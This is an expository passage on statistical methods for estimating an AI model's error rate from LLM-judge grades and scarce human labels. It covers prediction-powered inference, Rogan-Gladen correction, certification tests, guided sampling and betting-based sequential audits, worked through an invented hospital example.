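The hospital's experts can label only a few hundred answers, but an automatic judge can grade all 10,000. Suppose it marks 12% of them as wrong. The standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 10,000), or about 0.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 11.4% to 12.6%. But this interval is for the rate at which the judge flags answers, which may differ from the assistant's error rate. If the judge flags many right answers, grading more answers would narrow the interval without correcting those mistakes.

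We can estimate the judge's error by comparing its grades with human labels. Suppose the experts label 200 answers drawn at random from the log, without seeing the judge's grades. This table and the rest of the hospital example are invented, and the calculations below assume the experts are always correct.

| | Judge: wrong | Judge: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: wrong | 12 | 2 | 14 |
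| Experts: right | 10 | 176 | 186 |
| Total | 22 | 178 | 200 |

On the same 200 answers, the experts find an error rate of 7% and the judge finds 11%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, takes the judge's average over the whole log and adds the average difference between human and judge on the labelled cases. Let Y be the expert's label and f the judge's grade, both 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With N answers in the log and n of them labelled, the estimate is

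θ̂ = (mean of f over the N answers) + (mean of Y − f over the n labelled answers).

For the hospital, this is 12% + (7% − 11%) = 8.0%.

Because the experts' sample is random, the judge's expected flag rate E[f] is the same in the sample and in the log. The expected value of the estimate is therefore E[f] + E[Y] − E[f] = E[Y], which is θ, so the estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is.

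A bad judge makes the estimate less precise. Its variance is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

In the table, Y − f is −1 for ten answers, +1 for two and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 12/200 − 0.04² = 0.0584. The standard error is √(0.1056/10,000 + 0.0584/200), or 1.74 points. The 200 labels alone would have given √(0.07 × 0.93 / 200), or 1.80 points. The 10,000 automatic grades have hardly helped, because nearly all the uncertainty is in the second term, which shrinks only with more human labels. (The formula treats the log and the sample as separate. They overlap here, but the sample is only 2% of the log, so this makes little difference.)

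*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists the method's core assumptions, including that the labelled and unlabelled cases are comparable and that the predictor is independent of the data used for inference. The hospital's random draw makes the cases comparable. If the experts had labelled only the answers that staff complained about, the correction would apply to those answers rather than to the whole log. Guerdan et al. (2026), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, develop a method for combining human and simulated ratings when the human-rated sample is unrepresentative in this way.

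Independence is easier to violate by accident. If the hospital rewrites the judge's instructions until its grades match the experts' on these 200 answers, the judge will disagree with the experts less on the sample than on the rest of the log, and the correction will be too small. Labels used to improve the judge are design data, just like labels used to improve the assistant.

### Weighting the judge's information

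The same PPI estimate can be written as 7% + (12% − 11%). The judge flagged 11% of the sample but 12% of the log, which suggests that the experts happened to get a slightly easier set of answers. Untuned PPI therefore adds one percentage point to the experts' 7%.

That is too much, because many flags are false alarms. Of the 22 flagged answers, 12 were wrong (54.5%), and of the 178 unflagged ones, two were wrong (1.1%). A flagged answer is about 53 percentage points more likely to be wrong than an unflagged one, so each extra percentage point of answers flagged suggests only about half a point of extra errors.

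Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore give the adjustment a weight λ:

θ̂ = (mean of Y) + λ × (mean of f over the log − mean of f over the labelled answers).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original PPI. Any value fixed in advance keeps the estimate unbiased. The variance is smallest at

λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f)).

In the table, the covariance is 12/200 − 0.07 × 0.11 = 0.0523, and the variance of f is 0.11 × 0.89 = 0.0979. λ is therefore 0.0523/(1.02 × 0.0979), or 0.52. The tuned estimate is 7.5%, with a standard error of 1.37 points.

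The auditor can also get nearly the same answer by replacing each of the judge's grades with the error rate that the experts found among answers with that grade, then averaging over the log: 0.12 × 54.5% + 0.88 × 1.1% = 7.5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for right-or-wrong labels, PPI++ with the best weight is equivalent to an estimator of this kind in large samples.

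Tuning also protects against a useless judge, because λ then falls towards zero and the estimate depends mostly on the human labels. It also helps when the log is short. When Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated deforestation from 1,596 satellite observations and labelled most of them, untuned PPI gave wider intervals than the labels alone, while tuned PPI gave narrower ones.

### Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity

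An older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, comes from medical testing. It uses the judge's sensitivity q₁, the share of wrong answers it flags, and its specificity q₀, the share of right answers it passes. If the true error rate is θ, the judge should flag a share

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

of the log. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The hospital's table gives a sensitivity of 12/14, or 85.7%, and a specificity of 176/186, or 94.6%. With p = 12%, the corrected error rate is 8.2%.

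When the rates come from the same labelled sample, this correction has the same form as PPI++, with λ equal to 1/(q₀ + q₁ − 1). In the table, λ is 1.24, which is even further from the best weight than the 1 used by untuned PPI. The table below compares the methods. Its last column gives the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, an approximate one-sided 95% bound.

| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error (points) | Approximate upper bound |
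|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 7.0% | 1.80 | 9.97% |
| Tuned PPI | 0.52 | 7.5% | 1.37 | 9.8% |
| Untuned PPI | 1 | 8.0% | 1.74 | 10.9% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 1.24 | 8.2% | 2.1 | 11.8% |

Here the sensitivity–specificity correction does worse than using the human labels alone. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples the correction always has a higher variance than untuned PPI, and it also did worse in their simulations.

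The judge's sensitivity and specificity could come from another domain, so the hospital might need no labels of its own. This assumes that the judge treats right and wrong answers the same way everywhere, which is the label-shift assumption applied to the labels "right" and "wrong". Suppose the hospital keeps its own sensitivity but imports a specificity of 0.90 from another domain. The estimate becomes (0.12 − 0.10)/(0.857 − 0.10), or 2.6%. The 4.6-point difference in specificity lowers the estimated error rate by 5.6 points and makes the assistant appear better than on its benchmark.

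The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags right and wrong answers equally often, and a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. When Gemma 4 31B judged the answers of Gemma 3 12B, J was 0.64 in mathematics but only 0.18 in biology. J also depended on which model's answers were judged. When Mistral Large was the judge in biology, J was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's, and the interval for Gemma 3 included zero. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11.

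Reusing one model's rates for another is especially dangerous when the aim is to compare them. In one of Fiedler's MMLU-Pro comparisons, shared rates produced an estimated difference in accuracy that was negative with high confidence, although the true difference was positive. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting with shared rates gave more bias and lower interval coverage than using the raw grades. A hospital choosing between two assistants therefore needs human labels on answers from both.

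### Why a narrower interval may not support a certificate

The hospital could certify the assistant from the labels alone using the approximate bounds, since the upper bound of 9.97% is just below the tolerance. But the assistant fails the exact binomial test, which allows at most 12 errors in 200 labels, because the experts found 14. An assistant with a true error rate of 10% would make 14 or fewer errors in 9.3% of such samples, so the normal approximation would falsely accept it at nearly twice the permitted rate.

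The assistant also passes under tuned PPI, with a bound of 9.8%, but this method relies on the same kind of approximation. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their intervals reach the stated coverage only in the limit as the number of labels grows, and the hospital's interval depends on just 14 errors and 12 disagreements. The judge has added information, and the assistant may well deserve its certificate. If the hospital needs a strict 5% limit, it can use tuned PPI for its best estimate of the error rate and base the certificate on the exact test.

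The approximation can fail badly in smaller samples. Suppose the experts label only 30 answers and would disagree with the judge on 6% of all answers. About 16% of such samples contain no disagreements. The estimated variance of Y − f is then zero, and untuned PPI gives the judge's 12%, plus or minus 0.6 points, with no allowance for the judge's errors.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a software package that does not report any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo chose this cut-off partly by judgement, informed by his simulations and by earlier evidence that PPI does poorly with very few labels. The estimated weight λ is noisy in small samples, so evalstats pulls it towards a more stable value and allows for the remaining uncertainty. Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling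 the data, in evaluations with fewer than 100 cases.

Fiedler, who used the bootstrap throughout, found that PPI++ intervals stayed close to their nominal 95% coverage in simulations, even with poor judges. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Arawjo's warning, which concerns very small evaluations. Fiedler also says the simulated conditions favour methods that use separate human labels for each model, as PPI++ does.

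Skipping the correction is worse, because statistical tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, as Arawjo found. Arawjo also found that, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk is highest when human and judge agree almost perfectly. This is probably because close agreement removes random noise but leaves a small consistent bias, which then shows up in the test as a real difference.

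Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test specifically for certification. They convert the tolerance into the share of answers the judge would flag if the true error rate were exactly α:

α′ = (1 − q₀)(1 − α) + q₁α.

For the hospital, α′ is 13.4%. Feng and colleagues then subtract a margin for sampling noise and for uncertainty about the judge's two rates, and certify the system if the percentage of answers the judge flags is below the resulting cut-off. If the hospital knew the rates exactly, the cut-off would be 12.8%, and the assistant would pass because the judge flags 12% of its answers. With rates estimated from 200 labels, the cut-off falls to 10.5%, and the assistant fails. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the "oracle gap" and found it in every practical method they tested. Their own test also had less power than versions of PPI, but they accept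 this because it gives explicit information about the judge's errors.

The paper says its test controls false acceptance in finite samples. But the cut-off uses a normal quantile and estimated variances, so with only 14 known errors the hospital shouldn't treat it as exact. If the judge had caught all 14, the formula would have put its sensitivity at 100% with no uncertainty.

### Assuming limits on the judge's error

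With few labels, an auditor might get a better estimate by ruling out implausible values for the judge's error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) look for the combination of system error rate, judge sensitivity and judge false-alarm rate that makes all the observed labels and grades most likely. They restrict the judge's two rates to 75% credible intervals from the human-labelled cases, which are ranges that each contain the true rate with 75% probability, given those cases and a prior.

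For the hospital, this would limit the judge's sensitivity to about 70–92% and its false-alarm rate to about 4–8%. The best fit without limits already lies inside these ranges, so the estimate stays at 7.5%. The limits change the estimate when the best fit to the whole log has judge rates that the labelled cases make unlikely, which happens more often in small samples.

In tests on synthetic and real data, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all cases alike. A version that first groups cases by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. Shen and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for lower variance. This is reasonable for an estimate but riskier for a certificate, because a 75% interval will exclude the judge's true rate about one time in four, and the resulting bias could favour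 a bad assistant.

A hospital could instead assume limits on the judge's accuracy and use no labels. If the judge catches at least 75% of wrong answers and flags 12% of the log, the true error rate is at most 12%/0.75 = 16%. If the judge also flags at least 4% of right answers, the maximum falls to (0.12 − 0.04)/(0.75 − 0.04), or 11.3%. Neither figure would justify a certificate, and the hospital would need labels from its own log to support either assumption.

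### How many labels a judge can save

The value of a judge depends on the correlation ρ between its grades and the human labels. With the best weight, the variance of tuned PPI is

(Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)).

If the log is much larger than the labelled sample, n labels with the judge's help are as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) labels without it. In the table, the correlation ρ is 0.0523/√(0.0651 × 0.0979), or about 0.66, and ρ² is 0.43. With the 10,000 automatic grades, the hospital's 200 labels are therefore as informative as about 345 expert labels alone, a gain of 145. An infinitely long log would add only about five more.

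Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method using only these right-or-wrong labels and grades can do better than tuned PPI. Further gains require a better judge or extra information, such as the judge's confidence or the content of the questions.

Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The hospital's judge barely meets the 0.4 threshold, and its ρ² is uncertain. If it had missed five of the 14 errors instead of two, with the same ten false alarms, ρ² would have been 0.26, and the 200 labels would have given an estimate about as precise as 270 labels without a judge.

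The agreement rate, though more commonly reported, is a poor guide to how many labels a judge saves. The hospital's judge agrees with the experts on 94% of answers, but a judge that flagged 7% of answers at random would agree with them on 87%. The random judge would report the correct error rate on average, yet it would save no labels, because its grades carry no information about which answers are wrong. Dorner and colleagues show that such useless judges can exist at any agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100%.

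The main theorem of the paper subtitled "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data" states that if a judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the accuracy of the system it judges, then ρ² ≤ 0.5. The judge can therefore at most double the effective number of labels.

Counting mistakes shows why. The judge's mistakes are its false alarms plus the errors it misses, while the system's are the errors the judge catches plus those it misses. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system, it raises at least as many false alarms as it catches errors, so at least half its flags are wrong. The most useful such judge catches every error and flags an equal number of correct answers. It multiplies the effective number of labels by 2(1 − θ), which is 1.86 when the system's error rate θ is 7% and approaches 2 as errors become rarer.

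The theorem does not quite apply to the hospital's judge, which made 12 mistakes on the 200 answers, while the assistant made 14. A more general version covers judges that make ε times as many mistakes as the system, where ε is at most 1, and limits the multiplication to 2/ε. For the hospital, this limit is 2.3, well above the 1.7 it achieves.

Dorner and colleagues checked the theory on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by grading models against the judge's answers instead of the correct ones. Using the judge less than doubled the effective number of labels, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for experts comparing chatbot replies, the effective number never doubled. Letting the judge express uncertainty as a probability always helped, but not enough to double the effective number when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude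 3.5. The theorem depends only on the judge's accuracy relative to the system's, so it applies equally to newer pairs of models.

A judge can save more labelling when checking an answer is easier than producing one. Suppose the hospital has linked each type of question to the correct page of the current manual. The assistant must find the right rule, while the judge only has to compare the answer with the linked page. If this judge caught 13 of the 14 errors and raised two false alarms, ρ² would be 0.79 and the 200 labels would be worth nearly 900. Linking the pages also takes expert time, but the hospital could reuse the links until the manual changes.

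### When the judge shares the assistant's mistakes

Now suppose the hospital shortens its isolation periods, but the assistant and the judge both still use the old ones. Another 10% of the assistant's answers become wrong, and the judge approves them. It still flags 12% of the log, although the true error rate has risen from perhaps 7.5% to 17.5%.

A new random sample of human labels would reveal the problem. Many answers would appear in the table's cell for errors that only the experts found, and PPI would raise its estimate. The judge would save fewer labels, but the estimate would remain unbiased. Labels from before the change wouldn't help, because they describe the judge's errors under the old manual. If the experts see the judge's verdict before deciding, they may adopt its mistakes, and then even new labels could miss some errors.

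Shared mistakes can also make a better system look worse. Dorner and colleagues consider two-option questions where every system being tested correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as wrong, so the most accurate system gets the lowest score. They set up a similar case with real data, using GPT-4's answers to MMLU questions to grade Claude Sonnet and a series of imaginary, improved versions of it. GPT-4 answered 84% of the questions correctly, but its grades badly distorted the ranking.

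Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help, because they may all have learned the old isolation period. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* proves that a method which pools judges as if their errors were independent can remain worse than the best possible method, no matter how many judges are added. Better methods model the dependence, but they need some evidence of which errors the judges share.

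### Judges without any human labels

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) studies a case in which developers might try to do without human labels. An AI agent in finance or healthcare has to follow many outside rules, and each rule contains separate conditions, which Rhodes calls predicates. Ordinary code can check some of them, such as whether a firm keeps its logs for 24 months, but others need judgement, such as whether a disclosure is adequate. There are too many conditions for people to sort by hand, so a developer might ask a model which ones code can check.

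Four models from three laboratories agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but often disagreed on conditions taken from regulations. Some classified too many conditions as checkable by code, and others too few. On the rules of one deployed credit agent, all four made the more dangerous error of classifying conditions that need judgement as checkable by code.

One possible safeguard is to write code for each condition, run it on test cases and compare its verdicts with those of a reference judge, which is another model. Rhodes tried this on 173 conditions from the EU AI Act and accepted a condition only if the code and the judge agreed on every calibration case. Forty-three conditions passed. The safeguard looks useful, since code could actually check 79.1% of the accepted conditions, compared with about 67% of all 173.

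But the judge had given the same verdict on every test case for 38 of the 173 conditions, so agreeing with it on those was easy. The gate accepted 16 of them, and all 16 happened to be checkable by code. Of the other 27 conditions it accepted, only 66.7% were checkable (95% interval 47.8% to 81.4%). Code could check 62.2% of all the conditions on which the judge's verdict varied, so on those conditions the gate may have been no better than picking at random.

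Rhodes attributes the failure to the reference judge's similarity to the models that sorted the conditions, which means it tends to overlook the same ambiguities. Code that reproduces the judge's verdicts also reproduces its mistakes, and requiring closer agreement only reproduces them more closely. Asking one model five times was no better. Its consistency across attempts distinguished the two kinds of condition no better than chance, although only 20 conditions reached that test.

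Agreement among different models helped only when their biases differed. When all four models labelled a condition as checkable by code, they were right 97% of the time on regulatory text but only 83% on the credit agent's rules, where they shared a bias. A developer who saw only the unanimous votes couldn't have told whether the models shared a bias.

The study has a similar weakness, because a model also supplied the reference labels for the regulatory text. Rhodes partly addresses this with 53 financial rules that a person sorted without seeing the models' answers. The models again disagreed widely on these rules. The result for the credit agent comes from only 73 conditions, 24 of which need judgement, so the size of the shared bias is uncertain.

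Rhodes's preferred gate accepts code without asking a model for a final verdict. The code must read records that the agent can't alter, respond when the tester changes those records, and give the same result when the tester rewords them. On the credit agent's rules, the gate accepted 20 conditions and was wrong about three, while the models unanimously chose 41 and were wrong about seven. The gate made fewer mistakes mainly because it accepted fewer conditions, since its precision of 85% was only slightly higher than the models' 83%. Code can also pass these tests while checking only part of a rule. If the hospital wrote a program to check that every form number in an answer exists in the current manual, the program would still approve an answer that named the wrong form.

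## Choosing cases adaptively and stopping early

A simple audit draws a fixed number of answers at random and checks the result once. Software can make better use of the experts' time by selecting the most informative answers for them to label and indicating when they have labelled enough. Either change invalidates the calculation used in the simple audit, so the auditor needs a different one.

### Why guided samples need weights

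Suppose the assistant was unsure of 2,000 of the hospital's 10,000 logged answers and got 30% of them wrong, but got 2% of the other 8,000 wrong. The log then contains 600 + 160 = 760 errors, a rate of 7.6%. An auditor who suspects that the assistant errs more often when unsure might draw 100 answers at random from each group. The experts would find about 30 errors in the first sample and about two in the second.

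The plain average of these labels is 32/200, or 16%, which would make a good assistant appear far outside the tolerance. The average is too high because unsure answers make up half the sample but only a fifth of the log. To correct this, the auditor weights each label by the inverse of the answer's selection probability. Each labelled unsure answer represents 2,000/100 = 20 answers in the log, and each of the others represents 80. The estimated number of errors is then 30 × 20 + 2 × 80 = 760, which gives the right rate of 7.6%.

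The weighted estimate is correct on average even if the auditor guessed wrong about which group was worse. But the auditor has to know every answer's probability of being selected, and none of those probabilities can be zero. An expert who browses the log and picks out suspicious answers meets neither condition.

In active testing, software gives each case its own selection probability and may change the probabilities after every label. Farquhar and colleagues worked out suitable weights in 2021, in a method called the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE). If the auditor plans to label M of N cases, the mth label gets the weight

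v = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

where q is the probability with which the software chose that case from the N − m + 1 still unlabelled. If all the remaining cases were equally likely, the weight is 1. If the chosen case was half as likely as that, its weight is about 2, provided M is a small part of N.

### Neyman allocation

The auditor still has to decide how many labels each group should get. If a group makes up a share W of the log, has a standard deviation σ and gets n labels, it adds W²σ²/n to the variance of the estimate. One more label reduces this by about W²σ²/n². The best division makes that reduction equal in every group, because otherwise moving a label from one group to another would lower the variance. Each group's n is therefore proportional to Wσ. Jerzy Neyman published this rule, called Neyman allocation, in 1934.

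For right-or-wrong labels with error rate p, σ is √(p(1 − p)). That is 0.46 for the unsure answers and 0.14 for the others, so the products Wσ are 0.092 and 0.112. The table compares ways of dividing 200 labels.

| Method | Unsure answers | Other answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 40 | about 160 | 1.87 |
| In proportion to group size | 40 | 160 | 1.70 |
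| Neyman allocation | 90 | 110 | 1.44 |
| Mostly unsure answers | 180 | 20 | 2.60 |

With Neyman allocation, the 200 labels are as informative as about 340 random ones. The last row is worse than random sampling because each error among the 20 other answers would raise the estimate by four points. The rule also assigns more labels to groups with uncertain outcomes than to groups with many errors. A group that is wrong 95% of the time has the same σ as one that is right 95% of the time, so the first doesn't need more labels than the second.

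### What guided sampling saves in practice

Nobody knows σ before labelling, so practical methods estimate it with a surrogate, a second model whose predictions stand in for the missing labels. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation this takes by putting a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt instead of retraining it after each label, as earlier methods did. They tested versions of Llama 2 on four text-classification datasets with up to 400 labels. LURE reduced estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling, and a surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model ten times larger.

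These estimates were of log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily and so varies much more between cases than a right-or-wrong score. Guided sampling helps more when the score varies more, so the saving may be smaller when estimating an error rate.

Guided sampling did poorly when the larger Llama model was both surrogate and target on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. The researchers traced the problem to incorrect labels. Of the 45 cases with the highest loss, 75% were mislabelled, and the problem disappeared once they removed all cases above a lower loss threshold. This probably happened because both models were confident about these cases, so the software seldom chose them but gave each one it did choose a large weight. The hospital could have the same problem even with correct labels if the assistant and the surrogate both confidently give an outdated isolation period.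 The estimate would still be unbiased, but it would vary more from sample to sample.

Berrada and colleagues' method also gained little when used to test the strongest model on MMLU's harder questions. Their bootstrap estimate of the method's accuracy has no theoretical guarantee, and its nominal 95% intervals contained the true estimation error 88% of the time.

In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their answers. They first adapted LURE, but it didn't beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They blame LURE's weights, which become very large when a question is easy for the surrogate but not for the tested model.

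Their own method avoids individual weights. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the software measures how much the answers differ in meaning. It divides the questions into five groups by this measure, uses the surrogate's consistency within each group to approximate σ, and draws questions at random from each group. The approximation includes a constant that keeps the number of questions drawn from each group roughly proportional to the group's size, which limits the harm from a misleading surrogate.

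The method matched the precision of random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels (22.9% on average). On MMLU-Redux, for example, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 randomly sampled ones. In a separate comparison on that benchmark, allocating labels by group size alone reduced squared error to 91% of random sampling's, and Liu and colleagues' rule reduced it to 84%. Knowing σ exactly would have reduced it to 83%, so further improvement would have to come from better groups. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) describes another possible improvement, a method that also uses predictions and can work inside each group.

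Liu and colleagues used only benchmarks whose answers a program could convert to a standard form and grade. They expect open-ended answers to be harder, because noise in the grading can hide an improvement in the sampling.

### Dividing a budget between judge and experts

An automatic judge can also guide sampling, since experts learn most from checking the answers on which it is likely to be wrong. The hospital then has to decide how many answers to have judged, and how many of those to send to experts. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best division for a given budget. If the experts label a random share π of the judged answers, the best share is

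π = √[(c_g/c_h) × MSE/(V − MSE)],

where c_g and c_h are the costs of one judge grade and one expert label, V is the variance of the expert labels, and MSE is the mean squared difference between grade and label. If MSE is at least V × c_h/(c_h + c_g), the judge isn't worth using and π is 1.

In the earlier invented table, the judge disagreed with the experts on 12 of 200 answers, so MSE is 0.060 and V is 0.065. If a grade costs 1% as much as a label, the experts need to label 34% of judged answers (π), and the hospital saves only about 2% of the cost of reaching a given precision. If the auditor calibrates the judge by replacing its two grades with the error rates the experts found for them, 54.5% and 1.1%, MSE falls to 0.037, π falls to 12%, and the saving rises to about a third.

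The active version of the rule sends an answer to the experts with a probability proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, capped at 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to estimate how often GPT-4 would beat Claude 2.1 in comparisons from the Arena site. It reached a typical error of five percentage points with about 40% of the usual budget. However, the rater in the experts' role was itself a model, and the rule's settings came from comparisons of other chatbots.

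On a question-answering dataset with human labels, the active rule did little better than sending a fixed share of answers, chosen at random, to the expensive rater. The judge's estimated uncertainty hardly varied between answers, so it was little help in choosing which ones to send. When no related dataset was available, Angelopoulos and colleagues had the expensive rater label the first 200 cases to estimate the rule's settings. A hospital that can afford only a few hundred labels would have few left to assign adaptively.

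### Why repeated looks cause false acceptances

The other way to save labels is to stop early. Suppose the hospital uses the exact binomial test, which passes an assistant after 29 labels with no errors. If the true error rate is just over 10%, the assistant has a 4.7% chance of passing. If an error turns up, the auditor might continue to 46 labels, where the same test allows one error. This second attempt raises the total chance of passing to 7.2%, although each test alone keeps it below 5%.

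If the auditor checks after every label, this assistant has about an 11% chance of passing within 100 labels and about a 15% chance within 160. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. Each check is another chance for random fluctuation to push the p-value below the threshold, and the auditor stops only when that happens.

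An auditor who plans a few looks in advance can divide δ among them. A betting test allows any number.

### A betting test

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed a general version of this test in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the assistant's error rate is below 10%. Each time the experts label a randomly drawn answer, the auditor's wealth is multiplied by

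1 + λ(0.10 − Y),

where Y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and λ is the size of the bet. The assistant passes when wealth reaches 20.

If the true error rate θ is 10% or more, the expected multiplier is 1 + λ(0.10 − θ), which is at most 1, so no stopping rule can make expected wealth exceed the initial 1. Let p be the probability that wealth ever reaches 20, and suppose the auditor stops as soon as it does. Wealth is never negative, so expected wealth is at least 20p. Therefore 20p ≤ 1, and the probability of false acceptance is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks the results. This bound is known as Ville's inequality. To limit the probability of false acceptance to δ, the auditor sets the target wealth at 1/δ.

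For wealth to stay non-negative, λ must be between 0 and 1/0.9 (about 1.11). The auditor may change λ during the audit, but must set each value before seeing the next label. Restarting with a fresh unit after a bad run would give the assistant another chance to pass, which would break the 5% limit. Experts must also label the answers in random order, because starting with the easy ones could produce a long run without errors for a bad assistant.

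(An audit of one fixed log needs a small adjustment, because each labelled answer changes the error rate among those that remain. If the log held exactly 1,000 errors and the first 100 labels were clean, the rate among the rest would be 1,000/9,900, or 10.1%.)

With λ = 1, a right answer multiplies wealth by 1.1 and a wrong one by 0.1. Since 1.1³² is 21.1, the assistant passes after 32 right answers in a row, three more than the exact test requires. But recovering from a single error takes about 24 more right answers.

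### Choosing the size of the bet

An assistant with a 5% error rate is well within the tolerance but will usually fail if λ is 1. In a typical run of 20 labels with one error, wealth changes by a factor of 1.1¹⁹ × 0.1, or 0.61. With λ = 0.5, the factor is 1.05¹⁹ × 0.55, or 1.39.

Because wealth multiplies, its long-run growth depends on the average of its logarithm. At a 5% error rate, the average change per label is

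- for λ = 1: 0.95 × ln 1.1 + 0.05 × ln 0.1 = −0.025
- for λ = 0.5: 0.95 × ln 1.05 + 0.05 × ln 0.55 = +0.016

Expected wealth rises in both cases, but with λ = 1 the rise comes from a few lucky audits. About 19% of audits would start with 32 clean labels and pass, and in most of the others wealth would shrink towards zero.

Dividing ln 20 by the average change gives a rough idea of how many labels an assistant needs to pass.

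| True error rate | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 | 62 | 152 |
| 2% | 63 | 84 | 194 |
| 5% | wealth falls | 182 | 337 |
| 8% | wealth falls | wealth falls | about 1,280 |

The growth rate is highest when λ = (0.10 − θ)/0.09, which is 0.56 for an error rate of 5% and 0.22 for 8%. The hospital can take its first guess at θ from the benchmark, as when planning a sample size, and then adjust λ as the labels come in. A bad guess only reduces the test's power.

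The auditor can also split the starting unit between two bets and add up the winnings. With half on λ = 1 and half on λ = 0.5, a run with no errors passes after 37 labels. At a 5% error rate, the half on the smaller bet has to reach 20 alone, which takes about 42 more labels than starting with the whole unit on that bet. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) extends this idea with a method from investment theory that spreads the money over many bets.

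The betting test lets a hospital stop at any time, but it is stricter than the fixed-sample test if all 300 answers are labelled. With λ = 0.5, an assistant can then make at most 18 errors and pass, while the fixed-sample test allows 21. A hospital that will label 300 answers regardless should therefore use the fixed-sample test. The betting test suits a hospital that would like to stop early if the assistant is very good.

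The same method can produce an interval. The auditor runs separate bets against every possible error rate, not just 10%, and keeps the rates whose bets haven't reached the target. Repeating this after each label gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate in every interval. The auditor can check the latest interval after every label and stop when it is narrow enough.

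### Guiding the sample and stopping early

An auditor can combine the two techniques by betting on weighted observations. The weights make each observation correct on average, but they limit the size of the bet. Suppose the software draws 90% of its cases from the hospital's 2,000 unsure answers. The other answers make up 80% of the log but only 10% of the draws, so an error among them counts as 8 errors. To keep wealth non-negative, the bet size λ can be at most 1/7.9, or about 0.13. Even a perfect assistant would then need 239 clean labels to pass, compared with 29 under random sampling with the largest bet.

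Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, find that when some benchmark questions have a very low probability of selection, the bets have to be small and the interval shrinks slowly. In their tests on synthetic datasets, uniform sampling sometimes beat the more adaptive rules.

Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, reduce the problem with a method called ATLAS. They developed it for wildlife records from Kenya, where payments to landowners can depend on which species a dataset contains. Every record has a submitted label that may be wrong, and an expert can check it. ATLAS divides the records by submitted label and camera station, then repeats four steps:

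1. It predicts the error rate in each group from the checks so far.
2. It chooses a group with a probability based mainly on Neyman allocation, and draws a record from it at random. It reserves part of the probability for sampling by group size, so that no remaining group is ignored.
3. An expert checks the record. ATLAS takes its predicted error rate for the whole dataset and adds the difference between the expert's finding and the prediction for that record, weighted by selection probability.
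4. It bets on the resulting number, updates the confidence sequence, and stops if the interval is narrow enough.

The third step resembles prediction-powered inference, and the guarantee likewise holds even if the predictions are bad. The table gives the median number of checks needed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence. Both columns use ATLAS's predictions and bets and differ only in how the next record is chosen.

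| Dataset | Guided | Random | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife records | 603 | 814 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10N (small photographs) | 790 | 980 | 19% |
| ReImageNet (photographs) | 1,394 | 1,539 | 9% |
| CleanCoNLL (names in news text) | 281 | 293 | 4% |

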